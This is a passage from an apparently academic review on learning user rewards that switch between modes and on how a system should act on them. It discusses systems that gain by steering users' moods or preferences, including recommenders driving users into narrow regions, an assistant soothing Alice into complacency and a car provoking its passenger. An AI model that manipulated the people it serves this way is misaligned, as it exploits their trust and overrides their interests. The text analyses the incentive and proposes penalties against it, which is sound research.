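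However, this agent infers its own priorities. The method learns which priorities help the agent earn reward, and there is no user whose preferences could be used to check the result. Cao and colleagues also didn't compare the method with a model that has a few discrete modes. Their work does show that priorities can be a continuous function of recent events, which is a third possibility besides slow drift and hidden jumps. A system that observes those events could use a static reward function that includes them as features.

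Shehab and colleagues also assume that preferences change in steps, but they do not model the switches as a Markov chain. They look for the rewards that explain the behaviour with the fewest changes. Their algorithm starts at the end of the record and works backwards, extending the current interval for as long as one constant reward can explain it. When that becomes impossible, it marks a switch and starts a new interval. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of switches.

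The proof assumes that the researcher knows the exact probability of every action at every moment. With estimated probabilities, the method needs an enormous amount of data. In a 25-cell grid with 50 time steps and five true switches, it found all five in every run with 8 million trajectories, but an average of 3.5 with 1 million and 1.1 with 200,000. When data are scarce, an explanation with fewer switches fits within the margin of error, so the method misses real ones. It also assumes that every trajectory switches at the same moments. Drivers lose patience at different times, so pooling their records wouldn't help.

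There is even less evidence about users of language models. HorizonBench, described earlier, writes preference changes into artificial histories, so it can't show whether real users' preferences change in steps or gradually.

### Choosing the number of modes

Adding modes almost always improves the fit to the data that a model has already seen. A common remedy is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises each extra parameter:

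BIC = p × ln n − 2 × ln L,

where p is the number of parameters, n the number of observations and L the highest likelihood that the model can reach. The model with the lowest value wins. Another common method is to choose the number of modes that best predicts held-out data.

If our driver answers only the lorry question, a static reward has one parameter and a two-mode model has five: two answer probabilities, two switching probabilities and one starting probability. The persistent model gains about 0.088 in log-probability per answer, so the two-mode model would need roughly 100 answers in one unbroken chain to have the better BIC. With five features, the second mode would add eight parameters instead of four, and the number of answers needed would roughly double if each answer were as informative as before.

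The animal and robot studies show how much judgement remains.

| Data | Researchers | Modes reported | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirsty mice in the labyrinth | Zhu and colleagues | 2 | Lowest BIC |
| Thirsty mice in the labyrinth | Sheng and colleagues | 3 | Two obvious goals plus exploration, and smaller gains after three |
| Mice choosing between spouts | Zhu and colleagues | 3 | BIC allowed two or three, and three made more biological sense |
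| Robot arms | Sheng and colleagues | 4 | Further modes gave segments too short to interpret |

The same ten mice have two modes in one study and three in another. PRISM's held-out score doesn't determine the number of modes either, because it kept rising as modes were added. In the labyrinth it rose from −0.87 with one mode to −0.65 with three and −0.52 with six. On the robot data it rose from −2.52 with one mode to −0.82 with six, with no sign of levelling off. Some of this rise may again come from giving the network the action as input, since having more modes makes it easier to select one that fits.

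Zhu and colleagues see an advantage in setting the number of modes by hand, because a researcher can then choose how fine a distinction to draw. Other methods infer the number from the data, but they note that the standard ones represent persistence poorly, tending to create redundant modes and switch rapidly between them. A later version corrects this by favouring persistence, but it requires a lot of computation. For a system that serves a user, a more practical rule would be to add a mode only if it improves predictions of new answers and changes what the system should do.

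### Telling drift from steps

BIC and held-out prediction cannot show that preferences change in steps if no candidate model allows gradual change. Suppose a driver with no modes answers the lorry question 400 times and slowly becomes less patient, so the probability of choosing fast rises linearly from 0.1 to 0.9. A static reward predicts 0.5 throughout. A two-mode model can treat the first half as calm, with a probability of 0.3, and the second half as rushed, with a probability of 0.7.

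We calculate that the two-mode model's log-likelihood would on average be at least 26 higher than the static model's, even after allowing for the improbability of a single switch in 400 answers. The BIC penalty for its four extra parameters is equivalent to only 12, so a researcher who compared only these two models would conclude that this driver switches between modes. A straight-line trend, which has just one more parameter than the static model, would raise the log-likelihood by about 46 over the static model's, with a penalty of 3. It would easily have the best BIC of the three, but the researcher would find this only by including it in the comparison.

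A warning sign in such cases is that the number of modes selected by BIC rises as the researcher collects more answers, because each extra mode lets the model follow the slope more closely. For a user who really has two modes, the number should settle at two.

A fair test would use the same features and fitting method for the drift and switching models, and change only the rule for how the weights move. The researcher could then simulate records from the fitted drift model and fit the switching model to them. If the switching model does as well on these records as on the real ones, its success on the real ones is not evidence that preferences change in steps. Asking the same question often would also help. If a driver's probability of giving the fast answer jumps between 0.1 and 0.9, about half of the answers in a short run will be fast only by chance or if a switch falls within that run.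 If the probability drifts, it could stay near one half for a long time.

The Markov assumption needs to be tested separately from the assumption that preferences change in steps. With a fixed transition matrix, the chance of leaving a mode does not depend on how long the user has been in it. If the chance of switching depends on events such as provocations, it should be the same at the third provocation as at the first, provided the provocations are alike.

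The frustration counter breaks this rule. An agent with the counter gets past three barriers without switching 33% of the time, as would a memoryless agent with a 31% chance of switching at each barrier. But the counter makes the chance of switching rise from 15% at the first barrier to 30% at the second and 45% at the third. If a researcher could observe the modes directly, about 30 spells with up to three barriers each would be enough to distinguish the two agents at odds of 20 to 1. Our driver goes through a full cycle of calm and rushed about once every 25 choices, so 30 calm spells would take around 750 choices. Hidden modes would require more, and the study proposed earlier would collect only 200 comparisons from each participant.

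## What should a system do once it can infer the mode?

Suppose our driver becomes a passenger in an automated car that has learned both modes' rewards. The passenger's last two answers were slow and then fast, so the car's belief that the passenger is now rushed is 0.35. The standard rule is to weigh each mode's reward by its probability and pick the option with the highest total:

expected reward of ξ = Σ_j b(j) × R_j(ξ),

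where b(j) is the probability the car gives to mode j. Staying behind the lorry has a reward of 0 in both modes. Pulling out has an expected reward of 0.65 × (−2.2) + 0.35 × 2.2 = −0.66, so the car stays put.

With more options, the same rule can select a compromise. Suppose the car could also wait for a larger gap, which scores 0.6 on progress and 0.3 on closeness to other cars. Waiting has a reward of −0.36 for a calm passenger and 1.62 for a rushed one, and it isn't the best option for either. But its expected reward is 0.33, the highest of the three options. A car that acted only on the most likely mode would never choose it.

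### Planning when the mode can change

A car makes many choices in a row, and each one can affect the passenger's later moods. Planning then becomes a partially observable Markov decision process, which is a problem where actions change a state that the planner sees only through noisy signs. Here the hidden part of the state is the mode, and the signs are the passenger's answers and reactions. Leaving out the traffic, the value of a belief b is

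V(b) = max_a [ Σ_j b(j) R_j(a) + γ Σ_o P(o | b, a) V(b′) ],

where a is an action, o is what the car observes afterwards, b′ is the updated belief and γ discounts later rewards, as in inverse reinforcement learning. The first sum is the expected reward from before. The second adds the value of the situation that the action leads to.

This second sum can make a question worth asking. If the car has only the two lorry options and asks nothing, it will stay behind the lorry at the next choice too, for a reward of 0. If it asks the lorry question first, it will get a fast answer with probability 0.38, and the belief for the next choice will then be 0.67, enough to justify pulling out. The question raises the expected reward of that next choice to 0.29, so it is worth asking if the passenger's annoyance at being asked reduces the reward by less than that.

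### The gain from steering

The second sum also rewards the car for changing the passenger's mode. In Basu and colleagues' model, the last trajectory affects the next mode, and the car has some control over that trajectory. For example, it can leave a long gap in front, which makes another driver more likely to cut in.

Suppose the car can get a reward of at most 3 when the passenger is rushed and 2 when the passenger is calm. If the passenger is calm now, the switching probabilities from earlier give an expected reward at the next choice of 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 3 = 2.05 after a neutral experience and 0.81 × 2 + 0.19 × 3 = 2.19 after a cut-in. Provoking the passenger therefore adds 0.14 at that choice. Because moods persist, the effect shrinks by only a quarter with each further choice, and the total gain is about 0.56.

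Steering a passenger into another mode raises the total reward only if the gain exceeds the reward lost in causing the switch. With the calm weights from earlier, the cut-in itself has a reward of −3.2, so the car wouldn't provoke one for a gain of 0.56. Other provocations lose less reward. A passenger who gets impatient behind slow cars may barely mind the first few minutes, and a planner could gain by prolonging them. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the planner has a model of how experience changes moods and is told to maximise the total reward.

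### Why the answers don't license the comparison

The gain of 0.14 depends on comparing a reward of 3 in the rushed mode with a reward of 2 in another, and the passenger's answers don't show how rewards compare between modes. Subtracting 2 from every rushed reward would leave all the answer probabilities unchanged, but it would lower the best rushed reward to 1 and turn the gain into a loss of 0.14.

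A weighted sum of features hides this problem because it gives a definite number for each mode, but that number depends on how the designer defined the features. The designer could replace closeness to other cars with distance, defined as one minus closeness, and progress with delay, defined as one minus progress. If the weights are adjusted to match, all three versions in the table predict the same answers to the lorry question in each mode.

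| Features in the reward | Best lorry option when calm | Best lorry option when rushed | Mode that steering would favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress and closeness | 0 | 2.2 | Rushed |
| Progress and distance | 3.2 | 3.2 | Neither |
| Delay and distance | 2.2 | 0 | Calm |

(The calculation is our own, and it leaves the mode-utilities unchanged.) A planner could therefore try to agitate the passenger, soothe them or leave their mood alone, depending on units that the designer may have chosen without thinking about it.

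The unit of reward is uncertain, as is the zero point. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that unlimited comparisons under the softmax rule reveal how much better one trajectory is than another if the learner knows the noise level. Noiseless comparisons reveal only the order. Choices between gambles on trajectories reveal the relative sizes of the differences but leave the overall scale undetermined. To apply the softmax result to a user with modes, the learner would have to know the noise level in each mode.

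Suppose a rushed passenger answers hastily, so the same strength of preference produces only half the difference in log-odds that it would if the passenger were calm. The observed difference of 2.2 would then correspond to 4.4 on the calm scale. Pulling out would become the better choice when the probability that the passenger is rushed exceeded one third instead of one half, so the car in our opening example should have pulled out.

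If the car has a belief about the mode but can't affect it, rewards in different modes need only a common unit, because adding a constant to all the rushed rewards raises every option's expected reward by the same amount and doesn't change the choice. If the car can steer the user toward a mode, the rewards also need a common zero point.

Response times could help with the unit of utility, since people usually decide faster when they feel strongly. *Time will tell* (2018) develops ways to recover preferences from response times with fewer assumptions about noise. But using response times to add up different people's preferences requires an assumption about how each person's speed relates to strength of preference, which the paper likens to assuming that units of utility are comparable between people. Comparing modes would require a similar assumption, which looks doubtful for someone who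 does everything faster when rushed.

### Recommender systems that shift their users

Recommender systems have the same incentive, since the items they show can change what people like. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied this incentive with simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Each user has hidden preference weights, values an item by a weighted sum of its features, and picks from the recommended items by a softmax rule. The recommendations influence how the hidden weights change. This model is close to Basu and colleagues' model, but it has a continuous range of preferences instead of a few modes.

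The model represented preferences as angles on a circle, with users starting near 130 degrees. It made their choices more consistent around 80 and 270 degrees, so a recommender could get more engagement from users there. Users also tended to move towards preferences they expected the recommendations to satisfy.

Carroll and colleagues estimated such shifts with a neural network trained on 7,500 histories of ten steps each. The network uses the recommendations and choices so far to predict a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. The softmax rule turns this distribution into a prediction of the next choice, which they compared with the actual choice during training. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, they had the recommender make a recommendation, drew a simulated choice, added both to the history and repeated the process.

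On held-out histories, the network estimated preferences almost as well as exact inference with the true dynamics. It also predicted fairly well how users would change under purely random recommendations. The method has to assume a choice rule, because learning both the rule and the dynamics from choices alone seemed too difficult. But the estimates remained accurate when the researchers deliberately assumed a somewhat wrong rule.

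They then valued each item a user picked according to three sets of preferences: the user's current preferences, the user's initial preferences, and those the user would have had under random recommendations, which stand in for how people would change without a recommender. An unpenalised recommender maximised only the first value, while a penalised one maximised the sum of all three. "Short-sighted" recommenders looked one step ahead, and "long-term" ones maximised the total over the whole interaction.

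| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, unpenalised | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, unpenalised | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised long-term recommender got the most engagement by driving users into one narrow region. Judged by their initial preferences, the value of their eventual choices was about zero. The short-sighted recommender pushed users the same way, though less strongly. The recommender trained to maximise the sum had the highest sum, as expected, so the loss of engagement is more informative. The penalty reduced long-term engagement by 30%, to slightly less than the unpenalised short-sighted recommender gets.

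Carroll and colleagues trained these recommenders on the true users. When they used the neural network's simulated users instead, the true sums were 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without. The network ranked the two correctly but estimated the unpenalised sum at 7.17, more than twice the true value. With real people, only the estimate would be available, so an error that inflates the score of the most manipulative system is worrying.

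The experiment shows that the penalty can work in a simulation the researchers built to reward steering. It doesn't show how often real recommenders steer people. The sum also adds values under different preferences, which again assumes a common scale. A designer of our car could use the forecasting method without that assumption. With only neutral experiences, the passenger is rushed 20% of the time, so a plan forecast to raise this to 40% would deserve scrutiny whatever the rewards.

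### Eight objectives for a user who changes

Keeping users close to their natural course is one answer to a larger question that *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) addresses directly. In the paper's framework, the user's changeable state of mind determines the reward function, and the system's actions can alter that state. Each reward function can also score what happens while the user is in another state.

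In their main example, Bob gives a reward of −100 to being shown conspiracy theories and 10 to being left alone. Once he has seen them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and gives them 100. Over three steps, a system that adds up Bob's reward at each moment gets −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 by showing them every time and 30 by leaving him alone, so it prefers to show them. The planning equation for our car has the same flaw because it treats the mode as part of the state and scores each moment by the present mode, which amounts to this "real-time" objective.

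Carroll and colleagues compare it with seven others.

| Objective | Which reward function judges | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The user's present one at each moment | Rewards steering towards states that are easier to satisfy |
| Final | The one the user ends up with | Ignores every earlier view, so almost any influence can pay |
| Initial | The one the user started with | Can lock the user into old preferences |
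| Natural shifts | Those the user would have had without the system | Gives no credit for helping the user improve on that course |
| Constrained real-time | The present one, with no influence on how the user changes | Often permits little except inaction |
| Myopic | The present one, looking one step ahead | Can still favour clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged | One that the designer considers correct | Someone has to justify the choice |
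| ParetoUD | All of them, each with a veto over anything worse than inaction | Often permits only inaction |

Both long and short planning horizons can give a system bad incentives. They prove that if a permanent change raises the average reward a system can get, a real-time system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change. Our passenger's moods wear off, so the car can gain at most 0.56 from a single provocation, however far ahead it plans. Shortening the horizon reduces the incentive to influence the user but can create another. Clickbait, for example, earns more at once but disappoints the user later, so only a system that looks ahead has a reason to avoid it.

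They also give an example with exactly the same rewards and transitions as Bob's. When Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, she doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges and wants them even when she is tired. Many people would object to influencing Bob but approve of influencing Diana. A rule based only on the rewards and transitions can't treat the two cases differently.

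Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, is the most cautious attempt to avoid such judgements. It permits a policy only if the policy scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function. Among the permitted policies, it picks one that can't be improved under one reward function without getting worse under another. We infer that this avoids the problem of a common scale, since the policy is compared with inaction on each mode's own scale.

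For our passenger, if inaction means staying behind the lorry, the calm reward function assigns a loss of 2.2 whenever the car pulls out, even if the passenger is rushed at the time. The calm mode would therefore rule out every policy that ever pulls out, and the system would gain nothing from tracking the mode. A real calm passenger might be happy for the car to hurry on rushed days, but Basu and colleagues' queries can't reveal this because they cover only what the user prefers now.

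Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers face a trade-off. Designers can add value only where every reward function agrees, which may mean doing very little, or they can decide which kinds of influence are acceptable and risk getting it wrong. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a single correct objective exists, but they point out that people help each other acceptably without one.

### Whose reward counts?

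For a system with a few modes, this comes down to deciding which mode to serve.

Serving the present mode is the most natural answer when a choice has only brief effects. A passenger who wants quiet music now should get it, whatever they might enjoy tomorrow. Serving the present mode is harder to justify when the effects outlast it. If a car pulls out into a modest gap in traffic for a rushed passenger and causes an accident, the accident would affect the passenger long after they had calmed down. A system that plans ahead while serving whichever mode is present at each moment also has an incentive to steer the user toward modes that are easier to satisfy.

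When an action's effects are delayed, it makes more sense to serve the mode the user will be in when those effects occur. If a rushed passenger chooses a route whose difficult stretch is ten choices away, there is about a 0.75 probability that they will be calm by then, so the car should give the calm reward most of the weight. However, the system can influence which mode the user will be in. In an example from the 2024 paper, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily, and it learns that soothing her worries about health makes her more satisfied than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up content with a result she would once have found horrifying. A designer can reduce the system's incentive to change the user's mode by basing the weights on the modes the user would have been in without the system, if those modes can be estimated.

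The long-run average suits decisions that the user makes once and lives with in every mood, such as the car's default settings. With weights of 0.8 for calm and 0.2 for rushed, staying behind the lorry averages 1.32 more than pulling out. If the car can also wait for a larger gap, that option averages 0.04 against 0 for staying, although it is neither mode's first choice. The average requires both modes' rewards to be in the same unit, and a margin of 0.04 could easily change sign if the unit were slightly off. The weights must also be fixed in advance, because if they track how often the user is in each mode, the system can raise its score by changing those proportions.

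Finally, the system could serve the mode that the user endorses on reflection. It would then maximise only one reward function, so it wouldn't need a common scale to compare rewards across modes. This approach works best when people see a mood coming and ask for protection from it, such as a driver who says while calm, "Don't let me tailgate when I'm angry." But people are always in some mode when they reflect, and that mode can affect what they endorse. A calm Diana might endorse the nudges, while a tired Diana might say that she has thought about it and wants to be left alone. Overruling the tired Diana could be paternalistic.

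A practical first step would be to ask users about their other modes: "When you're in a hurry, should the car take gaps like this one?" The system could ask this once when the passenger is calm and once when they are rushed. The designer would then need to make a judgement only where the answers differ.

### What a static reward decides by default

A designer who fits a static reward also chooses which mode to serve, usually without noticing, because the fit depends on when the passenger answers the questions. If the passenger answers them all at home on a calm evening, the fit will be close to the calm reward. If the passenger answers on a commute and is rushed 60% of the time, 58% of the answers will favor the fast option, and the car will always pull out.

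A static reward has the advantage of scoring every moment with the same function, so the system gets no credit merely for moving the user into another mode, and the gain of 0.14 disappears. The system can still change the user as a side effect. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Derek longs to be a poet but would be miserable as one. An assistant that maximises his initial reward pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even after he has come to hate it.

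A reward that looks static may also stand for several reward functions. When a recommender adds up clicks, each click reflects the user's preferences at the time, so the system is maximising the real-time objective. When people rate a chatbot's answers after reading them, the objective is closer to the final one, since the answer may already have influenced the rating. Retraining on fresh data may not correct this, because a user whom the system has moved into a new state may ask to stay there.
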